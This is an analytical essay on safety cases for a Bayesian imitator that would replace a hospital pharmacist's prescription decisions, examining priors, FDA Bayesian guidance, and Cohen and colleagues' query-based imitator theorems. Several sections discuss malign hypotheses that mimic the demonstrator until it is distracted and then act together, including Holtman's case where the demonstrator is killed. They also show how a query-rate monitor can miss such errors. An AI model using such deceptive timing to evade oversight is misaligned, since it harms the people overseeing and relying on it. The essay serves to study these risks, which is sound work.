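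Finally, the assessor can average r(h) using their own credences, whatever prior the imitator uses. This is the only choice of weights that supports the subjective Bayesian's argument in every case. But it justifies the conclusion only for the assessor, and the patients or the hospital's board may have different credences. An assessor who is confident without good reason will also get a reassuringly low average. To persuade anyone else, the assessor needs grounds for their credences, and many of those grounds will be facts about other pharmacists.

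### Which pharmacists she resembles

Suppose one pharmacist in 10,000 nationally refuses some kind of order outright. The figure is one in 200 among those who work with rheumatology patients, and one in two among those who have seen a patient die of methotrexate poisoning. The hospital's pharmacist belongs to all three groups. Her risk under the imitator that never queries is therefore 0.0001, 0.005 or 0.5, depending on which group the assessor uses. All three are correct frequencies, but only the first is within the hospital's limit.

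Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A common answer is to use the narrowest group for which good data exist, but the amount of data shrinks quickly as groups get narrower, and the narrowest group contains only her. If an imitator has caused no catastrophe with any of n pharmacists, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pharmacists, and perhaps only 40 share her history.

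Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty, usually associated with frequentism, also affects versions of the other main interpretations of probability, including subjectivism. An assessor has one credence about the pharmacist as a hospital employee and another about her as someone who has seen a methotrexate death. Bayesians reply that the assessor should consider everything known about her at once. That is good advice, but the assessor must then judge how all those facts combine, and few records will cover people with the same combination.

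A subjectivist can escape the reference class problem by allowing any credences that are consistent with one another. *The reference class problem is your problem too* dismisses such accounts as "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's inferences or actions. This objection matters a good deal for a safety case because the hospital has no reason to rely on a credence of 10⁻⁴ if the assessor can't say where it came from, even though the mathematics is correct.

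*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when predicting for many individuals at once, though they cannot solve it for one individual. Suppose two ways of classifying 10,000 pharmacists give very different risks for 2,000 of them. An analyst can follow those 2,000 and see which predictions were closer. If the two methods disagree about one pharmacist, a year without a catastrophe is little evidence for either method. A health ministry is therefore in a better position than the hospital, even apart from how its total harm averages out.

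### Confidence in one's own prior

An assessor might sincerely believe the prior and still be too sure of it. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that Bayesian theory makes a kind of overconfidence compulsory ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). The argument concerns theorems showing that, for a large range of questions, a Bayesian's posterior will converge to the truth as data accumulate without end, except on a set of possibilities that has probability zero. That probability is assigned by the Bayesian's own prior, so the assurance of convergence relies on the same prior it is supposed to support.

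Belot asks what those exceptions look like. Suppose the imitator watches the pharmacist deal with one kind of borderline order forever, and has to judge whether she will approve all of them from some point on. No finite record can answer this, so Belot considers "open-minded" priors, for which further evidence could always push the imitator's credence above or below one half. The pharmacist could then approve orders until the credence rises above one half, mix in refusals until it falls below, and repeat this forever, so the imitator would never stop changing its judgment.

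A sequence like this exists for every open-minded prior. Belot shows that, in a precise topological sense, nearly all sequences defeat such a prior. A prior that isn't open-minded can settle too early, and it also fails on infinitely many sequences. Moving a little weight onto the sequences that defeat a prior may fix those failures, but the new prior will fail on others. Each prior still assigns its own failures a probability of zero. Belot objects that, for these problems, a Bayesian isn't allowed to like a method and still think it has some chance of failing in the long run, as a sensible person might.

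One line of reply concerns the convergence theorems' assumption of countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, points out that Bayesians who reject this rule can be as humble as they like. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, offer a stronger version of Belot's argument and extend Elga's reply. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the credences these replies call modest are deceptive. The assessor can stay out of this dispute because a class of 1,001 hypotheses contains no infinite list, so giving up countable additivity would change nothing.

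Huttegger gives a reply closer to the hospital's situation, arguing in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that most of the worry goes away if one thinks of convergence in terms of a large but finite number of observations. After any finite record, a Bayesian can give positive probability to still being wrong. Likewise, the hospital's claim covers one year, and the designer's bound for the never-querying imitator is 10⁻⁴, not zero. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problem in which typical sequences do lead a Bayesian to the truth, although every sufficiently complex class includes problems in which they don't.

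So Belot's theorem doesn't show that the hospital's figure is wrong, but a finite version of the complaint still applies. Suppose the designer lowers the total weight of the thousand refusing hypotheses from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹. The imitator that never queries doesn't use the prior, so it behaves as before and harms the same patients. Yet its prior-averaged guarantee is now a hundred thousand times better, so an assessor who accepts the designer's weights would be rewarding the designer for confidence alone.

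*Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity* discusses an older form of this objection, from the philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman. They complained that the convergence theorems describe what Bayesians believe will happen to their opinions, not what will happen. In response, the paper derives conditions under which opinions actually settle. An assessor can similarly ask for a bound on r(h) for each pharmacist in the class. A less demanding alternative is to keep the average but compute it with weights the designer didn't choose, preferably more than one set.

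### Asking for a low average under several priors

*For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision* (2015) accepts Belot's argument against anyone with a single precise prior, but argues that it doesn't neatly extend to people whose beliefs are represented by a set of priors. Robust Bayesian statistics also works with a set, here called Π, and looks for conclusions that hold under every prior in it. For the hospital, the requirement would be

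Σ c(h) r(h) ≤ ε for every c in Π.

This is an ordinary prior-averaged guarantee if Π contains one prior, and a worst-case guarantee if Π contains every possible prior over the class, including those that put all their weight on one hypothesis. Most of the useful sets are between these extremes. One example is the set of priors whose weights never exceed C times the designer's, and the average under each of these priors is at most Cε.

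Suppose three people each state a prior over the thousand-orders class. The designer still thinks the chance that the pharmacist refuses one kind of order is 10⁻⁴, spread evenly over the 1,000 kinds. The pharmacy manager puts that chance at 2%, but places 99.9% of it on 100 kinds of high-risk order, including daily methotrexate. A visiting inspector also says 2%, but spreads it evenly over all the kinds. The table gives the average risk of three imitators under each prior. The second and third imitators query the pharmacist the first time an order of a relevant kind arrives, and follow her answer from then on.

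| Imitator | Designer | Manager | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never queries | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Queries once about each of the 100 high-risk kinds | 0.00009 | 0.00002 | 0.018 |
| Queries once about all 1,000 kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the second imitator, the designer's figure is 10⁻⁴ × 900/1,000 = 9 × 10⁻⁵ and the manager's is 0.02 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. If Π contains only these two priors, the imitator meets the hospital's limit with 100 queries instead of 1,000. It also meets the limit under any mixture of the two, because the average risk under a mixture lies between the averages under its parts. The assessor therefore has to check only the extreme members of a set of priors. Adding the inspector's prior raises the maximum to 0.018, 180 times the limit.

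The whole result now depends on whether the inspector's opinion belongs in Π. A natural rule is to include every prior compatible with the evidence. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes a known problem with that rule, that the set can be so broad that evidence can't narrow it. For example, the set might include the opinion of someone who starts out as if they had already seen the pharmacist refuse a kind of order 10,100 times and approve it 100 times. After 10,000 real approvals, that person still gives a refusal next time a probability of one half. Someone even more stubborn would still expect a refusal after a million approvals. If the set includes opinions of every degree of stubbornness, no amount of evidence will make a refusal improbable under all of them. The assessor has to leave some out, which takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a prior,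 though a less delicate one.

Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, argues against using sets at all. Suppose someone's credences in a claim range from 10% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and a second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone who accepts a bet only if its expected value is positive at every credence in the range will refuse each bet, although taking both guarantees a profit of $5. A hospital that insists on unanimity could likewise refuse a good imitator, but that seems acceptable here because the hospital would still have its pharmacist.

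In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, each hypothesis is itself a set of probability distributions, so it can specify some things and leave others open. For example, a hypothesis might specify that the pharmacist always refuses daily methotrexate, but not whether she becomes stricter at the end of a night shift. This helps when the hypothesis class contains no complete description of her. When making decisions, an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open.

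The agent still has a prior over these partial hypotheses. Suppose the designer gives a weight of 0.99999 to the hypothesis that the pharmacist refuses only orders of the 100 high-risk kinds, if she refuses any, and the remaining 10⁻⁵ to one that places no restriction on what she refuses. For the imitator that queries about the 100 kinds, the worst risk is 0 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. The weighted total is 10⁻⁵, well within the hospital's limit.

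This calculation requires no assumptions about which of the 100 kinds she might refuse, or how likely each refusal is. But it relies entirely on the 10⁻⁵, which somebody has to believe. In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy expected infra-Bayesianism to clear up many philosophical confusions about priors, but admitted being unable to fully specify the correct prior.

### The FDA's draft guidance on averaging

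Regulators of medicines have had to decide when an average over a prior is good enough. Drug trials usually limit the Type I error rate, the probability that an ineffective drug will pass, to 2.5%. This guarantee applies to any ineffective drug, whatever anyone believed beforehand, but it doesn't give the probability that a drug that has passed is ineffective. Suppose trials detect 80% of effective drugs. If half of all candidates are effective, about 3% of the drugs that pass are ineffective. If only one candidate in ten is effective, the figure is about 22%. As the subjective Bayesian says, a regulator needs a prior to work out the probability that a particular drug is effective.

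The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) would allow averages over a prior to replace control of the Type I error rate, if the agency and the company running the trial agree. The company would then report figures such as the probability that the trial succeeds, averaged over a prior, and the proportion of successful simulated trials in which the drug really worked. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) interprets the draft the same way. The guidance is not binding, and it still recommends the conventional approach for some kinds of trial.

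The FDA's conditions would suit an assessor well. Someone can read a probability directly from the posterior only if they chose the prior as an accurate summary of belief based on the existing information, so a prior chosen merely as a learning bias doesn't qualify. The company has to fix and justify the prior before the trial and show that it didn't select only favourable studies. The FDA also distinguishes the analysis prior, which statisticians use to interpret the data, from design priors, which they use to generate the true values in simulations that test the method. It recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones. In the pharmacy, the imitator's prior corresponds to the analysis prior, and the priors of the designer, manager and inspector could all serve as design priors.

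The draft also deals with a reference class problem, because companies often want to use results from adults in a trial on children. For two diabetes drugs, reviewers decided that the disease was similar enough in both groups to justify this. The FDA warns that without discounting, the adult results could overwhelm the trial's results in children. One remedy is a mixture of two priors, one based on the earlier data and one that contains very little information. The weight on the first can represent the probability that the earlier data apply.

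An assessor could use the same method for population data about pharmacists. Suppose the average risk is 10⁻⁵ if the hospital's pharmacist resembles the recorded population and 0.5 if she doesn't, and the assessor is 99% sure that she does. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.005, which is fifty times the hospital's limit. To stay within the limit, the assessor would have to put the probability that she doesn't resemble the population below about one in 5,500.

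The precedent covers only drugs and biological products, and software that approves prescriptions is more like a device than a drug. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the agency's centre for medical devices has not adopted the draft, and in some recent cases has been more comfortable with Bayesian designs that can be justified by conventional error rates. A drug trial also produces data about the particular drug before the regulator decides, and with a mixture prior those data can shift weight away from earlier results that don't apply. The pharmacist's record can't shift the weight in this way if it includes no order for daily methotrexate and her other decisions fit both parts of the mixture equally well.

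## Testing the Bayesian imitator's theorem against a named demonstrator

If the pharmacist's record contains no order for daily methotrexate, an imitator may be unable to infer how she would treat one, but it can ask her. The cautious Bayesian imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* asks the demonstrator when hypotheses with enough weight disagree. Cohen and colleagues prove weight-dependent theorems about this imitator, so an assessor can apply them to one pharmacist without believing the prior. The theorems also depend on a threshold, α, that the designer must choose.

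### How the imitator decides

The imitator starts each decision by computing its posterior from the pharmacist's choices. It leaves out the actions it took by itself, because they are not evidence about her.

Next the imitator selects the top set, the hypotheses it will use. It ranks all the hypotheses from highest to lowest posterior weight and includes the nth if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of the first n. That combined weight is never more than 1, so any hypothesis with a posterior weight of α or more is always included. A smaller α lets in more hypotheses.

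For each available action a, the imitator then finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to a, and takes the action with that probability. If the hypotheses disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. The imitator queries with the probability left over, written θ:

θ = 1 − Σ min h(a),

where the sum is over actions and each minimum is over the hypotheses h in the top set.

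The earlier example had two hypotheses about how the pharmacist handles orders for full doses for patients with poor kidneys. Under the strict one she refuses 95% of these orders, and under the lenient one 20%. After she had refused three, the lenient hypothesis had a posterior weight of about 0.02. If α is 0.001, both hypotheses are in the top set. The imitator then approves the next order with the lower of the two approval probabilities, 5% from the strict hypothesis, and refuses it with the lower of the two refusal probabilities, 20% from the lenient one. It queries the other 75% of the time. After two more refusals, the lenient hypothesis would drop out of the top set, and the imitator would follow the strict one without querying. If α were 0.05, it would already be doing so after three refusals.

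As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the imitator never does anything the pharmacist would never do. If her probability of approving an order is zero, the minimum probability of approval across the set is also zero, so the imitator won't approve the order itself. If it queries her instead, she won't approve the order either.

Other actions can become more likely than if she had decided everything herself. Let d(a) be her probability of taking action a, and m(a) the minimum over the top set. The imitator takes a by itself with probability m(a), and she takes it after a query with probability θ × d(a). Since m(a) can't exceed d(a), the total is at most

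(1 + θ) × d(a).

In the kidney example, if the strict hypothesis is true, she approves 5% of these orders when working alone. With the imitator, the approval rate is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0875, which is 1.75 times as high, exactly the limit. No action can become more than twice as likely at any one decision, and the factor falls towards 1 as queries become rarer.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator to restrain a reward-seeking agent. Their argument depends on the imitator never assigning an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, and they report that no other help-seeking agent had been shown to have this property with high probability.

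### The chance of losing the truth

All of this requires the true hypothesis to be in the top set. Theorem 2 bounds the chance that it ever leaves. If its prior weight is w, then

P(the true hypothesis is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w.

The probability covers which orders arrive, what the pharmacist decides when her behaviour is variable, and the imitator's random choices, but not who the pharmacist is.

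The proof uses the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior weight, which jumps whenever the pharmacist does something she rarely does but never rises on average. In the kidney example, if the strict hypothesis is true, the reciprocal starts at 1/0.3, or about 3.33. With probability 0.95 she refuses the first order, and the reciprocal falls to about 1.49. With probability 0.05 she approves it, and the reciprocal rises to about 38.3. The probability-weighted average is again 3.33. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most one chance in k of ever reaching k times its starting value. For the posterior weight to fall from w to α, the reciprocal has to grow by a factor of w/α, so the chance of this ever happening is at most α/w.

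The same fact answers an objection that Hubinger raised in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose many malign hypotheses have more prior weight than the truth, match its predictions until they have pushed it out of the top set, and then together switch to the same harmful prediction. Cohen replied that the reciprocal of the truth's weight doesn't increase in expectation, so it was unclear what pushing the truth out could mean. Hypotheses that only match the truth's predictions can't reduce its weight. They can keep it out of the top set only if α was too high from the start.

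If a pharmacist always approves or always refuses each kind of order, the true hypothesis gives probability 1 to everything she does. Its weight therefore never falls, and any α up to w is certain to keep it in the top set permanently. Theorem 2's bound of α/w is needed for demonstrators whose behaviour varies.

If a catastrophic action is one she would never take, the imitator can take it only after the truth has left the top set. Her yearly risk is therefore

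r(h) ≤ α / w(h).

This has the same form as the bound ε/w(h) from a prior-averaged guarantee. But somebody has to prove the average ε, whereas α is a setting that a designer can lower to reduce the risk, by accepting more queries.

### How many queries, and which other events

Theorem 1 concerns the cost in queries. If θ is the query probability at each step, A is the number of available actions and E is an average over what happens with this demonstrator, then

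E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, where s = A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The sum is finite even over an endless run, so steps with a high query probability must become rare, but the queries need not stop. For example, if the query probability θ were 1/√t at step t, its cubes would add up to only about 2.6 over all time, while the expected number of queries would reach about 2,000 after a million steps and keep growing.

The factor α⁻³ comes from the proof. Cohen and colleagues first show that a weighted mixture of the leading hypotheses learns to predict well. A hypothesis with weight α in the mixture can be about 1/α times as wrong as the mixture, or α⁻² times when the errors are squared. Up to 1/α hypotheses can be in the top set, which adds the third factor of 1/α. The bound is on cubes because the imitator gets evidence only when it queries, which multiplies each squared error by another θ. Cohen and colleagues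 call the dependence on α unfortunate and leave open whether it can be improved.

Theorem 5 covers events that the demonstrator might cause herself, though rarely. Earlier imitation theorems assumed a limit on how bad any outcome could be. Cohen and colleagues object that people keep devastating events very improbable, and that a demonstrator might have an arbitrarily good reason for giving an event no chance of happening. They therefore want events that are improbable when the demonstrator acts to stay improbable when the imitator acts, however bad those events are.

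Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the demonstrator decides everything. Let q be the probability, with the imitator running, that the event happens and the truth has never left the top set. The theorem applies if neither she nor her surroundings react to whether she or the imitator made a decision. With x = (t²s)^(1/3) and y = x/(3p^(1/3)), it can be written as

q ≤ [x / (3 log y − 3 log log(1 + y))]³.

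This limit on q shrinks towards zero as p does, but extremely slowly. The proof multiplies the factors (1 + θ) over all the steps to get a simpler inequality, p ≥ q × exp(−x/q^(1/3)), and then solves it for q. Setting q to 1 shows that the theorem is useful only when p is below exp(−x). At or above that value, the inequality allows the event to be certain under the imitator.

### The travel agency's numbers

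The simulated travel agent lets us compare these bounds with an actual run. She serves three clients and chooses four yes-or-no restaurant features for each. Her probability of choosing "yes" for a given feature and client is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses. The paper doesn't state their prior weights, but the posterior it prints is consistent with equal weights, so w is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. There are 17 actions (16 combinations of features, plus doing nothing), and α is 10⁻¹⁴.

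By Theorem 2, the chance of ever losing the truth is at most 10⁻¹⁴ × 531,441, or about 5.3 × 10⁻⁹. Some clients want a Michelin star every time and quit after the first restaurant without one. The agent would never send them to an unstarred restaurant, so the chance that the imitator ever does is also at most 5.3 × 10⁻⁹, however long it runs.

Theorem 1 bounds the sum of the cubed query probabilities at 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12), or about 2.2 × 10⁵⁰. But a run has 32,768 steps and no cubed probability exceeds 1, so the sum can't exceed 32,768. The imitator queried about 487 times on average in the 20 runs, and the sum of the cubes should be smaller still, because cubing a probability never increases it. A less cautious α would not make the bound useful, since even with α as large as w it would be about 3 × 10²⁵.

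The number of queries depends on how fast evidence accumulates. Suppose the agent says "yes" to some feature one time in three, but under a rival hypothesis she would say it two times in three. Each of her choices doubles or halves the odds in favour of the truth, and doubling is twice as common as halving. After about 140 queries the odds have typically grown by a factor of 10¹⁴, enough to drop the rival from the top set. Three clients would therefore need about 420 queries, close to the 487 observed. By the same calculation, reducing α to 10⁻²⁸ would only double the number of queries.

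A table in the paper shows how cautious this makes the imitator. After 1,000 steps of one run, the agent's true probability of choosing a certain combination for the second client was 2/9. The imitator would choose it unaided with probability only 1/9, because the top set still included a hypothesis that the evidence had made about four million times less likely than the truth.

The imitator can be cautious with few queries in this example because the hypotheses keep making different predictions. In the thousand-orders class, the hypotheses mostly make the same predictions, so the imitator may need 1,000 queries. Christiano has described a similar hard case, in which any safe imitator must query at every decision.

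Theorem 5 is needed for the clients who like variety. Such a client quits if the restaurants so far make some other set of tastes more than 100 times as likely as the client's own. The agent would hardly ever lose a client this way, but she could through bad luck. For a full run, x is about 6.2 × 10¹⁹, so the theorem is uninformative unless her own probability of causing the event is below exp(−6.2 × 10¹⁹), a decimal with about 27 billion billion zeros after the point.

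A cruder argument gives a tighter bound than Theorem 5 at this length. Since each step at most doubles the probability of what happens, q can't exceed 2^t × p. With 32,768 steps, this bound becomes informative when p is below about 10⁻⁹⁸⁶⁴, which is still extremely small but far larger than exp(−6.2 × 10¹⁹). Theorem 5 would give the tighter bound only in runs longer than about 10⁵⁰ steps. A better bound on queries would not be enough to fix the theorem's bound, because even if the query probabilities added up to exactly 487, the factors (1 + θ) could still multiply to as much as 10²¹¹.

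No client quit in any of the 20 runs. This is mild evidence about the clients who like variety, because a loss rate of up to about 14% per run is consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level.

For a single mistake, as opposed to a long pattern of them, an assessor can avoid multiplying. Suppose about ten orders a year are for daily methotrexate, and the pharmacist would let each one through by an oversight with probability one in a million. Her own yearly risk is 10⁻⁵. With the imitator, and with the truth in the top set, the probability for each order is at most 1 + θ times as large, and the assessor can add these probabilities over the orders. If T such orders arrive and the imitator is expected to query about Q of them, her slip probability p becomes a yearly risk of at most

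p × (T + Q).

Q can't be more than T, so the imitator at worst doubles her risk, to 2 × 10⁻⁵. This bound follows from the algorithm alone, without Theorem 1 or Theorem 5. The assessor would then add α/w for the chance that the algorithm discards the true model.

### Choosing α without knowing w

The usable guarantee therefore depends on α/w. To keep this ratio within the hospital's limit of 10⁻⁴, the designer must set α at least 10,000 times smaller than w, the prior weight of the hypothesis describing the pharmacist. Cohen and colleagues likewise advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w.

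Nobody knows w, because the designer knows the weight of every hypothesis but not which one is the demonstrator's. A designer who knew that would not need an imitator. Cohen and colleagues say that w has to be estimated and that they can't offer general guidance on how, because it depends entirely on the prior.

An assessor can't tell whether a value of α is safe without comparing it with the hypotheses' weights. Suppose the designer of the thousand-orders class sets α to 10⁻⁶. Each hypothesis in which the pharmacist refuses one kind of order has a weight of only 10⁻⁷, so the top set contains only the hypothesis in which she approves everything, and the imitator behaves exactly like the one that never queries. If α is 10⁻¹¹ instead, all 1,001 hypotheses start in the top set, and the imitator asks about each kind of order when it first arrives.

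If the class is finite, the designer can solve this by setting α to 10⁻⁴ times the smallest weight in the class. The bound of 10⁻⁴ then holds for every pharmacist in the class, which makes it a worst-case guarantee. In an infinite class the weights must add up to 1, so they become arbitrarily small and every α leaves some hypotheses without a useful bound. The designer could calculate the total prior weight of those hypotheses, but the assessor would have to believe the prior to treat that total as the chance that the pharmacist is among them.

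In the 2021 discussion, Christiano guessed that the weight w for a realistic model of a human was probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴. Cohen answered that the first demonstrations would quickly eliminate most rival models and raise the weight, and the paper informally suggests something similar. But the designer would still need to estimate the raised weight before setting α.

Cohen also pointed out an advantage over Kosoy's delegative agent, whose bounds depend on assumptions about how often the advisor takes unsafe actions. The cautious imitator requires only a guess about w, not a list of dangers or an estimate of how likely the demonstrator is to cause each one.

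If that guess sets α too low, the imitator calls the pharmacist so often that everyone notices within a week. If it sets α too high, the imitator rarely calls, and nothing seems wrong until the first order for daily methotrexate. A hospital will therefore be under pressure to raise α. Cohen imagined a malign hypothesis in this position, waiting for the operators to "quietly increase alpha after the billionth query". A safety case that relies on α/w should specify who may change α and require a new assessment whenever someone does.

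A later design avoids some of the guesswork by giving up imitation. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a reward-seeking agent that treats very large losses as possible although it has only received good rewards. This makes it cautious about anything new, and it hands control to a mentor when its predicted reward falls below a fixed level. The bound on how far the agent falls short of its best mentor depends on the logarithm of 1/w, where w is now the prior weight of the true environment, so a very small w weakens this bound far less than it weakens Theorem 1. However, the agent's safety guarantee covers only events that a short program can recognise, and the agent doesn't copy anyone, so this design couldn't support the claim that the hospital's system will approve only what this pharmacist would approve.

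### Holtman's ten billion hypotheses

Koen Holtman, another participant in the 2021 discussion, constructed a case that shows what happens when α is too high. In it, the demonstrator works alone with the imitator and keeps a big hammer to smash the imitator if it misbehaves. Every hypothesis except the true one describes an agent with its own goal and an accurate model of the world, including the hammer. All these agents therefore do what the demonstrator expects until the demonstrator is distracted. Then they all choose the same action, which kills the demonstrator.

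Holtman saw that the imitator would query at that moment if the truth was still in the top set, but worried that the truth might have dropped out, since the paper proves that queries become rare. Cohen replied that the rare queries happen when they are needed. The imitator doesn't need to query while the malign hypotheses agree with the truth, and it queries as soon as one in the top set disagrees.

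Holtman's numerical example has 10¹⁰ hypotheses with equal prior weights, and α is 10⁻⁴. All of them have predicted everything correctly so far, so their posterior weights are still equal. The nth hypothesis in the ranking then has 1/n of the combined weight of the first n, and it joins the top set only if 1/n is at least 10⁻⁴. The top set therefore contains 10,000 hypotheses, chosen by whatever rule breaks ties. If that rule is random, the chance that the true hypothesis is among them is one in a million, so the imitator almost certainly kills the demonstrator without asking.

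Holtman also found that setting α below 1/10¹⁰ fixes the problem, because the top set then contains all 10¹⁰ hypotheses, including the true one. The true hypothesis gives the fatal action a probability of zero, and the others give zero to every other action, so the imitator is certain to query. The demonstrator's answer then refutes all the malign hypotheses, so in this case safety requires only one query.

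This is consistent with Theorem 2. With w at 10⁻¹⁰ and α at 10⁻⁴, α/w is a million, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the truth stays in the top set. The case shows an assessor that the requirement on α is more than a technicality of the proof. Holtman added that a designer who wanted a higher α, to make the imitator learn faster, would have to give the truth more prior weight than the malign hypotheses. According to Holtman, a prior favouring short programs wouldn't do this, because many harmful goals are simpler to describe than the demonstrator's real one.

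The imitator would also fail to notice its mistake. In Holtman's story, the hypotheses start to disagree after the killing, so the imitator queries a dead person, who does nothing. It records this as the demonstrator's choice and gradually concludes that the demonstrator's policy was to be killed and then do nothing. A similar failure can occur in the pharmacy. If the imitator approves daily methotrexate without a query, it adds nothing to the pharmacist's record and its posterior doesn't change, so it will approve the next such order as well. Its query rate stays low, so a hospital that monitors the rate for signs of trouble won't detect the error.

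### Applying the bound to the pharmacist

The hypothesis that the hospital's own pharmacist refuses only daily methotrexate has a prior weight of 10⁻⁷, and α is 10⁻¹¹. If that hypothesis correctly describes her, the imitator's chance of ever approving a daily methotrexate order is at most 10⁻⁴. The chance is in fact zero, because under that hypothesis she always refuses such orders. This holds even if the designer's prior weights represent nobody's beliefs. The weights only need to be large enough relative to α, which the assessor can check for each hypothesis that might describe her.

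Lowering α leads to more queries, and Theorem 1 is far too loose to predict how many. For a small class like this one, the hospital can count them directly, since 1,000 kinds of order need at most 1,000 queries. For a larger class, it would have to rely on simulations or trial runs. An imitator that queries too often would be a nuisance but wouldn't invalidate the bound on r(h).

The bound applies only to an imitator that does the calculation exactly. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues call the general version intractable and say nobody yet knows how to approximate it efficiently. A small collection of trained models might stand in for the top set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the collection covers every important possibility. Even the travel agency's half a million hypotheses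 are manageable partly because the posterior splits into 12 separate features.

A hospital that wants the theorem to apply to its real software has a reason to keep the hypothesis class small and simple, because the posterior is then easy to compute and the smallest weight is easy to find. But a small, simple class is less likely to contain a hypothesis that describes the pharmacist, who may, for instance, change her mind after reading a new guideline. If no hypothesis describes her, her prior weight is zero, and no positive α is small enough for the theorem to apply.

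## Checking whether the prior contains this person

The class of 1,001 hypotheses leaves out almost every real pharmacist, because real pharmacists refuse more than one kind of order. Suppose the hospital's pharmacist refuses daily methotrexate and also refuses penicillin for patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. The first such penicillin order arrives before any order for daily methotrexate. The imitator queries her, and she refuses it. Every hypothesis except one gave that refusal a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule eliminates the other 1,000. Under the remaining hypothesis, she refuses only this kind of penicillin order and therefore approves daily methotrexate. The top set, which holds the hypotheses the imitator still considers, now has one member, so it contains no disagreement. The imitator will approve the first order for daily methotrexate without a query, whatever the value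 of α.

### What one hypothesis has to get right

Realizability requires a single hypothesis that assigns every action exactly the probability that she would take it, after every history that might occur. Cohen and colleagues let hypotheses depend on the whole history of orders and decisions, so a hypothesis can describe a pharmacist who becomes stricter late in a shift. It can also allow for causes that are never recorded, such as a new guideline she might read at home. The hypothesis can include a small chance each day that her behavior changes, with her later decisions as evidence of whether it has.

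The designer has to think of including a hypothesis in which the person's approval rate changes. Suppose the person approves one kind of borderline order 90% of the time before reading the guideline and 10% of the time afterwards. Among hypotheses with a single fixed probability, the one that best fits the whole year may be 50%, which is wrong on every day of the year.

Adding richer hypotheses also leaves less prior weight for each one. If the designer splits each of the thousand refusing hypotheses into 365, one for each day on which she might start refusing, each hypothesis's weight w falls from 10⁻⁷ to about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. To keep α/w at 10⁻⁴, α must fall to about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

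Cohen and colleagues mention that the class could instead contain every program that computes its choices in linear time. A human arguably belongs in that class, since a brain has the same maximum processing power for each decision. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski makes that observation in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), a post about ruling out harmful hypotheses, but doubts that anyone could search such a class. Demski's deliberately low estimate is that finding an exact copy of one brain would mean considering 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, which assumes only 100 neurons with ten settings each.

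Cohen replied under the post that realizability was realistic "in theory", but did not think anyone could compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain. So the two agree that the assumption is unrealistic in practice. Software that a hospital can run will almost certainly not have the pharmacist's exact rule among its hypotheses. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) also calls realizability impractical, while noting that much of the theory of imitation relies on it.

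### The Sally example

If no hypothesis is exactly right, a good approximation might not be enough. In the same discussion, Demski gives the example of an imitator of a woman called Sally, who has many small quirks, such as opinions about flowers, butter and salt, that nobody could infer from one another. After a while, the hundred leading hypotheses all predict her well in ordinary situations, but each happens to be right about a different quirk, for example a benign one about flowers and a malign one about butter.

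Then butter unexpectedly becomes a huge part of Sally's life. The benign hypothesis predicts her badly and falls out of the leading hundred. If all the benign hypotheses drop out this way, only malign ones remain. They can then all predict the same harmful action at the same moment, and the imitator will take it without a query.

Theorem 2 makes this unlikely when one hypothesis is exactly true and α is far below its weight, but the protection disappears otherwise. Suppose the best benign hypothesis puts the pharmacist's chance of approving some kind of order at 90%, and a malign rival puts it at 60%. Each approval multiplies the rival's weight relative to the benign hypothesis's by 0.6/0.9, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.4/0.1. If the true chance is 90%, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, so the rival gains nothing on average. If the true chance is 60%, the average factor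 is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 4 = 2. After about 44 of these decisions, the benign hypothesis will typically have become a million times less likely relative to the rival, even if it is right about daily methotrexate and the rival is wrong.

Cohen replied that quirks should cause errors in benign and malign hypotheses alike. There should be a benign and a malign hypothesis that are both right about butter and wrong about flowers, and another such pair the other way round. Whichever quirk becomes important, both members of a pair gain or lose weight together, so the outcome still depends on the relative weight of the benign and malign versions. Cohen added that a generally intelligent system would produce new hypotheses over time, and could easily combine one that is right about butter with one that is right about flowers.

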